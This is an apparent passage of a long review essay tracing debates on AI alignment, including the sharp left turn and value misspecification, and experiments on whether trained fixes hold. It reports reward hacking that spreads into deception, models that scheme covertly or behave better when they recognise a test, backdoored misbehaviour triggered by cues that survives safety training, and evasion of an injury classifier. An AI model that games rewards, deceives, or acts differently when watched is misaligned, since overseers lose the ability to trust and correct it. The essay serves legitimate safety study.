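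On 14 September Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their effect on the world. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, and had then assumed smooth progress by default. Yudkowsky took the human case as evidence about which minds are possible, since natural selection added fairly few genes to an ape and the result could master many fields at once, including ones none of its ancestors had encountered.

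Human evolution is good evidence that some small changes to a mind bring large gains, but it doesn't show how developers would come across such a change. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent might take a different path from evolution, since GPT-3 and MuZero already had broad but shallow ability. He also found it very plausible that AI would first become general while still weaker than a human. He did not think this would give people years to prepare, because someone could then run the same design with 100 times the computing power.

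Christiano answered that he expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the time it became as fast as they were, just as cultural evolution overtook genetic evolution when it became as fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. There must have been such a time, but it helps people prepare only if it lasts long enough for them to notice. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI. That is an instant in evolutionary time, and he thought the equivalent for AI might be a month.

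When the discussion resumed on 21 September, Christiano asked why an AI working alone would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal. Yudkowsky compared asking for early signs of such a jump to asking what *Homo erectus* had done to the climate. He said Christiano had stories about why this comparison was unfair, but that he, Yudkowsky, did not accept them.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

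In April 2023 Pope told one such story in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits their genes, which natural selection has changed only slightly. Humans also lose most of what they learn, but they pass some of it on through culture, so their children don't start from nothing.

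Pope estimated that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, while natural selection makes one. If one ten-thousandth of that learning enters the culture, about 120,000 adjustments survive. Pope counted each brain adjustment as equal to a generation of selection but thought the brain's adjustments were probably worth more.

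On this account, human ability could rise rapidly without any sudden change in the brain. Brains had been improving gradually for a long time, but this had achieved little because each generation's learning was lost. Once culture preserved even a small part of that learning, progress sped up enormously, and a species can make that gain only once.

Pope argued that AI developers have no comparable gain left to make. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of small networks, delete each one, and keep only a slight improvement to the design. Instead, they spend most of their computing power on training one large network. They usually start each new model from scratch, but it uses several times as much computing power as the last one, so saving the earlier work would add little. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, all the earlier models together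 used only about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope would expect a jump like the human one if developers did three things:

- They create a learning process inside the main training process, with a training signal of its own that takes no account of human values.
- They give the inner process about a billion times as much optimization as the outer one.
- They let the inner process run without supervising it or intervening.

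Evolution did all of this with brains, which learn from rewards and from errors in their own predictions, not from genetic fitness. Pope thought no sensible developer would do the same, even one who cared only about ability. He compared evolution to a car company run by insane clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other companies can learn almost nothing from that about making their own cars safe. Researchers had tried training methods with an inner and an outer process. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner process as in the outer one, but later work got about the same results with almost none in the inner process.

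Pope still thought a fast takeoff could happen, either because AIs contributed more and more to AI research or because they sought out their own new training data, for example by running rapid biology experiments. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and thought researchers could study both in existing systems. He considered AIs seeking out their own data riskier, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its design.

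He also expected most alignment methods to survive AI-driven research. He listed eight methods and eleven recent advances in AI, and did not expect any advance to make any method useless. The main exception was interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because different designs may need different tools. He urged researchers to test this by picking a method and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance weakens the method.

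### Whether the human case counts as evidence

Pope's post won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which prompted several long replies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responding point by point, did not see why the inner process had to be a billion times stronger, rather than just better at the relevant work, or why anyone had to create it deliberately. Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for a jump with the same cause as the human one, not for every possible jump.

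Mowshowitz also thought Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff, AIs doing AI research and AIs seeking out data, looked a lot like culture, because humans work out how to teach other humans and prepare material for their children to learn from. He expected progress to speed up enormously if an AI could do research as well as a person, but faster and in many copies. Pope considered the resemblance to culture slight for AI research and moderate for AIs that seek out data.

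Mowshowitz and Pope disagreed mainly over the word "no" in Pope's title. Mowshowitz imagined a history in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argued that anyone who learned of such a history would worry less about AI, so the actual history should make people worry more. Pope replied that this imagined history was close to impossible, because the sudden jump in human ability was almost bound to happen once culture could preserve learning.

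To illustrate the disagreement, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps, and that if they do, the human jump was certain. The table shows how far the human jump should raise that 50%, depending on how likely the jump was without any such tendency.

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Probability of a general tendency afterwards |
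|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

Pope's title is literally true only in the last row. If he is only fairly confident in his explanation, the human case is still weak evidence for a general tendency, much weaker than Soares believed.

One commenter tried to find Pope's conditions in the AI industry as a whole. Companies copy whatever does well on benchmarks, which acts as a weak outer process, while each training run is a far more powerful inner one. Some companies may also wait until a run has finished before testing the model thoroughly. Pope replied that no developer would suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than anyone before. The commenter thought this missed the point, because a better algorithm could produce a jump without extra computing power. Pope agreed that jumps from other causes were more likely, and said his post was mainly about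 what evolution can show.

### What changed when humans acquired culture

Kulveit questioned the explanation itself in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Passing on what one has learned is so useful that many ways of doing it without genes have evolved. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons are mirror neurons, which respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Kulveit concluded that monkeys could already copy a great deal of behaviour, so it is odd that they did not preserve more of their learning if doing so would have helped them so much.

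He suggested that culture might instead be a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the more successful ones multiply. This process led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. To show why the difference matters, he imagined a 128-bit spell that gives a 50% fitness advantage to any ancestor who repeats it exactly. Those ancestors could already remember and pass on 128 bits, but they didn't know the right ones. Ability could therefore jump as soon as somebody found the spell, even if brains had been improving smoothly.

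We also can't work out what started the change by looking at modern humans, because they have evolved alongside culture for about ten thousand generations. Kulveit made the comparison with dogs, noting that chihuahuas are more loyal than wolves, but it would be wrong to conclude that their ancestors already had a hidden surplus of loyalty.

In the comments, Kulveit argued that Pope treated culture as more data, whereas language may be more like new software. Similarly, a modem lets people send far more information through a telephone line without changing the wire. Cannell replied that the other channels can't carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. If so, language is still the important step, and a new way of encoding knowledge could arrive more suddenly than knowledge accumulates.

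Another commenter doubted that human ability had jumped very sharply. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago with only a moderate advantage over its relatives, and did not take up farming until about 12,000 years ago. People then invented farming independently in six places, which is hard to explain as a single lucky discovery.

Kulveit shared Pope's scepticism about strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about sudden change, and did not claim that AI would jump in ability. He objected that Pope's argument begins with "if we understand the mechanism", and we don't. He also suspected that AI training still has some large waste to remove. For example, if someone explains a new idea to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the idea doesn't carry over. This is quite like the loss of an animal's learning when it dies. Neither man estimated how much developers would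 gain by preserving what models learn in use.

In 2021, Yudkowsky partly anticipated Pope's account when he said that humans went from handaxes to nuclear power with the help of new mental techniques, which could spread very fast because they needed no change to the brain. He and Pope therefore largely agree about why human progress was fast, but Yudkowsky attributes its breadth to the brain, while Pope attributes it to science, which keeps giving people more kinds of things to learn from. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn engineering, so the brain must matter a good deal. Pope can accept this, because he says only that brains improved gradually.

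### Byrnes's alternative

Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is too unlike the probable training of AGI to support detailed predictions. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he based his own argument on how people make discoveries. They generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Byrnes thought Pope had explained how humans pass ideas on, which language models can also do, but had left out selecting and building.

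His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, improves in a similar way by playing against itself, because the rules always determine who has won. Software that checks proofs can provide a similar test in mathematics. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such test, so people have to judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense.

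Pope had described a similar process in his reply to Mowshowitz. A model produces many answers, a judge picks the better ones, and developers train the model on those and repeat. He expected this to stop working in most fields once the judge's scores no longer matched real quality. Byrnes replied that judgement can improve without an outside check, as it did for the mathematicians who built their subject long before proof-checking software existed. He granted that people usually need experiments too, but argued that some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and that many discoveries can still be made from data already published. If he is right, people cannot tell how far an AI has advanced by counting its experiments.

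Byrnes also rejected the idea that humans made their gain only once. He was confident that if the goddess Ev returned after another 100,000 years, people would surprise her even more, because they are still making discoveries and building on them. He distinguished this accumulation of discoveries from AIs designing better AIs, which he compared to early humans breeding cleverer children, something they never had to do.

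In 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models did little selecting and building on their own. He mentioned that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI has since proved such conjectures, but computers can check proofs, so this is weaker evidence about AI's judgement in fields where they can't check the work. Byrnes expected the jump in ability to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and feared that people would waste that time.

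Byrnes accepted part of each of the optimists' main arguments but was not fully convinced by any of them.

| Optimists' argument | What Byrnes grants | Why he still worries |
|---|---|---|
| People will take part at every step | This is how they use current models, and it works well | Somebody will eventually build AIs that make discoveries alone |
| An AI's good motives will last as it learns | It might apply its creativity only to the problem people set | It might also find creative new ways to satisfy its own drives |
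| Developers can shape motives more directly than Ev did | Such plans are not certain to fail | The motives must survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world |

Byrnes conceded to Soares and Yudkowsky that experiments and logic expose false ideas in every field but do not expose bad goals. He was less sure about Soares's further argument, made in a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, that an AI able to make discoveries must reflect on its own thinking and that this would lead it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes judged this step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed" and thought the outcome might depend on how developers had trained the AI.

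Byrnes supported testing AIs before release but did not think it could make anyone very confident that they would stay safe. An AI that runs a company has to keep learning things that nobody can predict, and its goals may change as it learns. He compared this to the way a person's values change over decades, which nobody can find out by watching that person answer one question.

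## 2022 to 2026: experiments on whether trained fixes hold in new situations

In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky hoped that the nonprofit Redwood Research would find out all, or at least a tenth, of what a model really learns when people train it to avoid violence. Christiano had proposed the project.

### Redwood's violence filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and is meant to add a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. A language model writes possible sentences. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates how likely each one is to describe an injury, and the system discards any that score above a threshold. The team counted every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe, because it wanted methods for AI that must not fail even once.

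The classifier first learned from 166,210 passages that people had labelled. Contractors then wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to do so, and the team added these to its training data. GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more examples. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. The three rounds produced nearly 19,000 training examples.

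Afterwards, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But in a large sample of ordinary passages, the classifier missed 2 injuries out of 2,447, the same number as before the attacks. Much of this reliability came from a strict cutoff. The system discarded anything the classifier scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, and the stories were hardly any worse.

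Some of the remaining failures were blatant. In one, a quiet scene between lovers in a garden continues with "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by irrelevant text about patrol vehicles. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* suggests the gentle opening and irrelevant ending made the passage look like another kind of writing.

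An early version of the filter also rejected every continuation it checked for a scene with a nuclear bomb, except an author's note saying this was the writer's first story. The note described no events, so nobody was hurt in it. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, although the language model was producing sentences at random and had no plan to get past the filter.

The team had hoped to build a system in which no one could find a failure. It later judged that it had fallen well short and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. The training may have been only a patch, because the team suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

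The team did not conclude that the method cannot work. It had retrained the classifier only a few times, and the contractors had mostly written examples with borderline injuries. The classifier was also too weak to follow some of the stories. In one, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out. In the next sentence the timer runs out, with no mention of the injury. A model that misses this injury lacks understanding, while Yudkowsky was worried about systems that understand people well but have learned the wrong rule.

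The result fits his expectation that a model will learn something other than the rule its trainers intended. It is weaker evidence against Shah, who had said he would not expect even GPT-3 to have the right concepts. The team hoped that more capable models would be easier to fix, because if causing a catastrophe takes skill, a model only has to refrain from causing one.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

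Later in 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and five others at DeepMind) described cases in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In one case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a second player often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a player that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

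Another agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields. The researchers trained it in games of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in games of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, didn't do this.

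Language models made similar mistakes. The prompt for DeepMind's Gopher contained ten examples in which a computer asks the user for the two unknown numbers in a sum before answering. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was.

*Goal Misgeneralization* also discusses a well-known earlier case, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses to explain the problem. An agent in a video game received a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent learned to go to the end of the level and ignored coins elsewhere. Shah and his co-authors found that training it with more varied levels prevented this.

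The agents received correct rewards in the sphere, apple and coin games, so these cases support Yudkowsky's claim that training on a goal does not install that goal. The remedies support the view that developers can discover such faults in weak systems and correct them, but the developers have to know what to vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than whatever its user prefers. Its developers would not have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

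*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an AI that predicts the results of its actions and then scores them. If its scoring is biased, better predictions can make matters worse by helping it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Shah and his co-authors designed many of their cases to produce a failure, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often they would happen in stronger systems.

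### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They studied a more realistic fault called reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as deceiving people and cooperating with malicious characters.

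The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training, in which human feedback rewards good answers to chat-like questions. The misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out longer tasks by itself, according to the summary in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that what a system learned from rated emails would carry over to building nanosystems. Here, what the system learned from chats did not fully carry over even to longer tasks, a much smaller step. A developer who tested only chats would have thought the fix had worked.

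Three other measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the instruction broke a link between cheating and general misalignment that the model had learned from human writing. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

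Inoculation is almost the reverse of a patch, since it leaves the observed fault in place and changes what the model learns from it. Its success somewhat supports Shah's suggestion that training can attach an AI's behaviour to concepts it already has. If rewarding one kind of cheating can worsen a model's behaviour in general, rewarding good behaviour in the right way might improve it. However, the model in the study was not hiding a long-term plan well enough to defeat its developers' tests, so the result doesn't show that inoculation would work on a model that could do so.

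### Fixes that fail when a prompt recalls the bad training

Dubiński and colleagues tested several fixes on models that had learned bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The fixes made such behaviour rare or absent in the usual tests. The team then changed the questions to resemble the bad training examples, for instance by asking for an answer formatted as a Python program or setting the question on a fishing trip.

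| Fix | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the question recalls the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mix insecure code with four times as much harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix poisonous fish recipes with four times as many harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| Train on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code | near 0% | 0.41% |
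| Have users request the insecure code for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row is for GPT-4.1 and the others are for GPT-4o. When a question resembled the bad examples in some way, the models gave harmful answers on many subjects, not only code or fish.

Inoculation could fail in the same way. The team trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same format as those answers. Adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost eliminated this. But when the same instruction appeared in a test, nearly every answer named Hitler. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led to many answers naming Hitler.

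These are the clearest examples so far of a fix that hides a fault from testers without removing it. Developers who did not know which examples had caused the fault would probably not guess what to test. Hubinger and colleagues had reported a related result in 2024. They deliberately trained models to misbehave after a particular trigger and found that the misbehavior could survive several kinds of safety training.

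The examples fit Yudkowsky's description of patches better than his explanation of why patches fail. He expected an AI to find a way around a patch because it was searching for the best route to its goal. These models instead respond to cues they associate with their training, and the fishing trip example involved no opportunity to seize power.

The third row of the table also supports the optimists' view. In earlier tests, unrepaired GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers up to 65% of the time when questions resembled programming tasks. Training on ten thousand harmless chats removed nearly all of these misaligned answers.

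Less misbehaviour also remained after inoculation when conditions were closer to Anthropic's. After GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, repeating the inoculation instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's wrong answers. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. All these experiments were small and trained models to copy examples, so it isn't clear how much misbehaviour would remain after companies' much longer training by trial and error.

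### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. They wrote principles against such behaviour and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about the principles before acting.

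They then measured covert actions across many situations unlike those in training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction is what Shah's side would hope for, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces only narrow patches.

But the models often recognized that they were being tested. The researchers showed that this recognition itself made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it caused some of the improvement.

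A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model never acts covertly in situations it identifies as tests, but does so in 10% of all others. If it recognizes 20% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8%. If training only helps it recognize more tests, raising that share to 95%, they will measure 0.5%, though the model behaves no better in real use. The actual study is less extreme, because some covert actions remained and the models' reasoning often referred to the principles. If a system could always tell a test from real use, the measured rate would reveal almost nothing about its behavior in real use.

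### Ten faults and a hidden test

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives better evidence that fixes can hold in new situations. In this study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each method could use up to about half an hour of training on one chip.

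For each fault, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers graded a method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising honest answers from 60% to 80% would count as one half. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing a fault in only one kind of test.

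The researchers also kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method improved results on the hidden benchmark too. The best methods reduced almost every fault in simulated conversations of up to five turns. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A fix therefore seems more likely to hold if its training covers several forms of the fault, which agrees with MacDiarmid and colleagues' findings on varied safety training.

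The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the researchers trained each larger model separately rather than repairing a small model and then making it more capable. The result supports Christiano's reply that developers can repeat the training at each level of ability, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction that a patch will break when the same system becomes much stronger.

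The researchers chose these faults because benchmarks can measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks that people cannot easily check. If AI systems do these tasks, they may make errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, and developers may be confident in an AI they have failed to align. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught some form of cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

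### Models that aim to please the grader

A model that acts to get a high score will learn to pass whatever test its developers use, so every fix would look successful. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI described a way to look for this reward-seeking.

Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one style of programming, and it adopts that style. The change may be an attempt to get a better grade, or the model may have inferred that the user prefers that style too. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained models on invented documents that taught them that the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers another, then observed which preference the models followed.

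The method can test Yudkowsky's warning that an AI may learn to pursue the ratings themselves. Behaviour that served the grader at the users' expense would support his warning, while behaviour that served the users instead would support Shah's hope that training can attach behaviour to the right concept.

The researchers also suggest using contrasting beliefs to measure other tendencies that models might hide when they recognize a test, which was the problem in the anti-scheming study. But the method works only if a model believes the invented documents, and a far stronger AI might realize they are false.

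## 2023 to 2026: language models and the participants' revised positions

Højmark and colleagues could assume that a language model understands what its grader and its users want. This was still a forecast when Shah and Yudkowsky talked in 2021. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave reasonable answers to most moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Some people thought MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it had before, and Matthew Barnett argued this in October in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

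### Barnett's argument

Barnett thought MIRI had expected trouble with something between understanding values and caring about them. He did not claim that MIRI had predicted AI would fail to understand people.

| Goal | Did MIRI expect it to be hard, in Barnett's view? | What he thought GPT-4 showed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI understands what people value | No | It mostly does |
| People have a usable description of those values | Yes | They nearly do, at the level of an average person |
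| An AI makes those values its own goal | Yes | He drew no conclusion |

Barnett used "a usable description" to mean a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. Developers could connect this function to a system that searches for outcomes with high scores. An AI that merely understands values might not provide such a function, because it could lie or stay silent when people asked it to judge an outcome. GPT-4 answers such questions openly, and Barnett expected its successors to judge pictures and other inputs as well as text.

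Barnett supported his reading with MIRI's writing. In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a wish-granting device to move their mother away from the centre of a burning building, without saying that she should arrive unhurt. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task." A year later he called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to make this kind of mistake.

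He also anticipated the reply that average human judgement is not good enough for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's essay had described the missing information as the judgements that "you would make," and an ordinary brain contains those.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into the AI's preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much developers have to get right. A developer could guess a goal consisting of one yes-or-no detail half the time, but a goal with twenty such details only about once in a million tries. He compared GPT-4's grasp of values to better ball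 bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might need but which were never the obstacle to building it.

Barnett complained that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was answering. Another reader then restated the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted. Yudkowsky thinks values are a small target that training is unlikely to hit by chance. Barnett thinks developers can now describe the target very briefly, by telling a system to ask GPT-4 what is good.

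One objection was that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short a description, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, but a language model inside the AI could use everything the AI knows.

A more technical objection concerned which goal training would select. Suppose it takes 30 bits of information to pick out human values within an AI's model of the world, and 20 bits to pick out high ratings. If both goals fit the training examples and each extra bit halves a goal's chances, training is about a thousand times as likely to select high ratings as human values. An AI with a better model of the world might need only 20 bits for human values and 10 for high ratings, but the ratio of their chances would stay the same. On this argument, GPT-4's knowledge helps only if it makes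 human values easier to pick out than competing goals.

Soares had trouble seeing what Barnett was claiming. He had no doubt that an AI could say what to do if a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part of describing values was finding concepts that remain good when something very powerful pursues them as far as it can. Ordinary people couldn't do this either, he thought, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligence could use.

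His best guess was that developers should have the AI refer to what careful people would conclude, rather than try to describe good outcomes themselves. He warned against using GPT's model of those people in their place, because small errors in how it represents their reasoning could lead to very different futures. He put choosing a goal at less than 20% of the alignment problem and thought it would be much harder to get an AI to pursue any chosen goal.

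Barnett asked Soares to name something people could do that models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that if developers trained the next models only on data from before 1991 and asked them what superintelligent machines should do, the models would not think of this indirect approach. He admitted that this would be only a loose test of the relevant ability.

Bensinger repeated Yudkowsky's argument that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals, because indifference to people does not make anyone worse at chemistry. A critic answered that developers choose what training penalizes, so if half of the examples concern good conduct, training will penalize bad conduct as much as false beliefs.

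Bensinger then imagined developers training an AI to make as much diamond as possible. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi might decide that making diamonds was the best way to get permission, and it would score just as well as one that wanted to make diamonds. The critic thought continued training would refine an AI's values as it refines its knowledge. For example, an AI that had learned never to lie would lose points until it learned that lying to Nazis is acceptable. Training can correct faults that show in behaviour, but Bensinger's diamond maker would show none until it no longer needed its developers' approval.

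### What the earlier texts support

Good evidence supports MIRI's denial that it had expected AI to fail to understand human values. MIRI warned in its technical agenda, which Barnett quoted, that an AI able to work out its operators' intentions would still need to be built to pursue them. The scaled-up MuZero in Yudkowsky's 2021 story understood people well enough to manipulate them. In June 2022, before GPT-4, Soares discounted good answers to moral questions as evidence of alignment. He also recalled telling staff at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find moral questions no harder than others. GPT-3 existed by then, so neither statement shows what he expected ten years earlier.

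Barnett's reading has support too. In his Arbital article on deference, Yudkowsky described the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value, and said that critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for learning one. He made the same complaint about CIRL in Shah and Yudkowsky. Both complaints are about describing values, which is a separate problem from making an AI care about them.

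However, Yudkowsky wanted a description that a superintelligence could safely maximize, and GPT-4 has not provided one. Readers noticed that people were using "human values" both for what people say when asked and for what they would conclude after ideal reflection. GPT-4 is good evidence about what people say, but much weaker evidence about what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

MIRI got the order of events wrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." The remark was about how soon one ability would follow the other. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched humans at science in general, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

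The order matters if people can use a weak AI's command of language to align a stronger one. One critic suggested making systems think in sentences that people can read. Bensinger agreed that this research was worth trying, and MIRI had started such a project, but he did not think it solved a major part of the problem.

Yudkowsky weighed the evidence differently from Barnett. He considered it slightly good news that language models might be at the centre of advanced AI, but very bad news that AI was coming from deep learning, because nobody understands how the resulting networks work. He added that the concepts he would want to guide an AI, such as having little impact on the world, are not values that humans hold, so an AI would not find them in human writing. A reader replied that people do write about those concepts, even if they don't live by them.

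In 2021, Shah had made a bolder suggestion than Barnett's. He expected an advanced AI to have human concepts already and asked whether training might connect its behaviour to the right ones. GPT-4 largely confirmed the first part, earlier than MIRI had expected. Whether training can make that connection depends on what controls a model's actions, and the later experiments on fixing behaviour through training gave mixed results.

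A year later Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his wording. He restated his main point as a claim about behaviour. He said that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to follow a badly stated goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users intend. A reviewer called his essay extremely important but said the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress."

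### Three further exchanges

Alexander had asked Yudkowsky why an AI that developers punish for stealing would learn only to avoid getting caught. In Alexander and Yudkowsky, he also suggested that it might learn honesty by accident. He gave the example of a five-year-old who steals cookies and gets caught even when he thinks he won't. The child may decide never to steal, and keep that rule after he becomes clever enough to get away with it. Yudkowsky thought children could learn some rules this way, such as never pressing a red button, but he thought their attitude to theft came from evolved instincts about cheating.

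Alexander then asked whether an engineer could copy the brain's structure and give it a child's experiences. Yudkowsky answered that those experiences are not even in a format that gradient descent can use. Alexander realized he had overlooked that evolution and childhood shape a person at different times and by different methods, while a single process does both jobs for an AI.

Yudkowsky summarized nearly all the difficulties of aligning AI with current methods as developers being unable to measure what they really want, unable to train the AI in the environment where it has to work, or both. He also said that even if as many as three of the things he expected to go wrong went as well as they do in children, this would not save anyone. That partly answers Shah's 2021 question about whether refuting one argument would change Yudkowsky's outlook.

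He said that a system that could play *Minecraft* and discuss its strategies with human teammates would be a huge advance in alignment research, though nowhere near enough. Language models can now explain their plans fluently, but he wanted explanations of the strategies a system was actually using.

In March 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published an account of a long discussion with Soares. They disagreed about whether developers could train an AI to do important research, including alignment research, without making it dangerous. Soares thought that by default such training would almost certainly produce an AI that sought power and had not properly absorbed the safety its developers wanted. Karnofsky thought this outcome was possible but much less likely, at least with some training methods. Ngo had named the same disagreement as the crux on the first day of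 the 2021 conversations.

In his essay *Deep Deceptiveness*, from the same month, Soares argues that an AI may come to deceive people even after developers have trained away every deceptive habit they can find. He reasons that deception is useful for many goals, so an AI with good general reasoning will keep rediscovering it.

In December 2022, Christiano had a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour thought alignment researchers could not easily tell whether they were making progress. Christiano was almost certain that they could study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies worked. If deceptive AI turned out to be a problem, he thought there was more than a 50% chance that they could study that too.

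Christiano described training a planner together with a supervisor that judges its plans. Alfour asked how the supervisor could judge plans far more dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked in return why the planner would cope with the new situation if the supervisor did not. Both would be parts of the same network and receive the same information. If the planner used a calculator, for instance, the supervisor would see the result.

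Alfour also worried about AIs that use tools and keep notes on the internet. Christiano agreed that a plan to disempower humanity could arise from a model and its notes together, without the model itself representing that plan. A fix trained into the model might then miss the problem, and so might tools for reading its internal workings.

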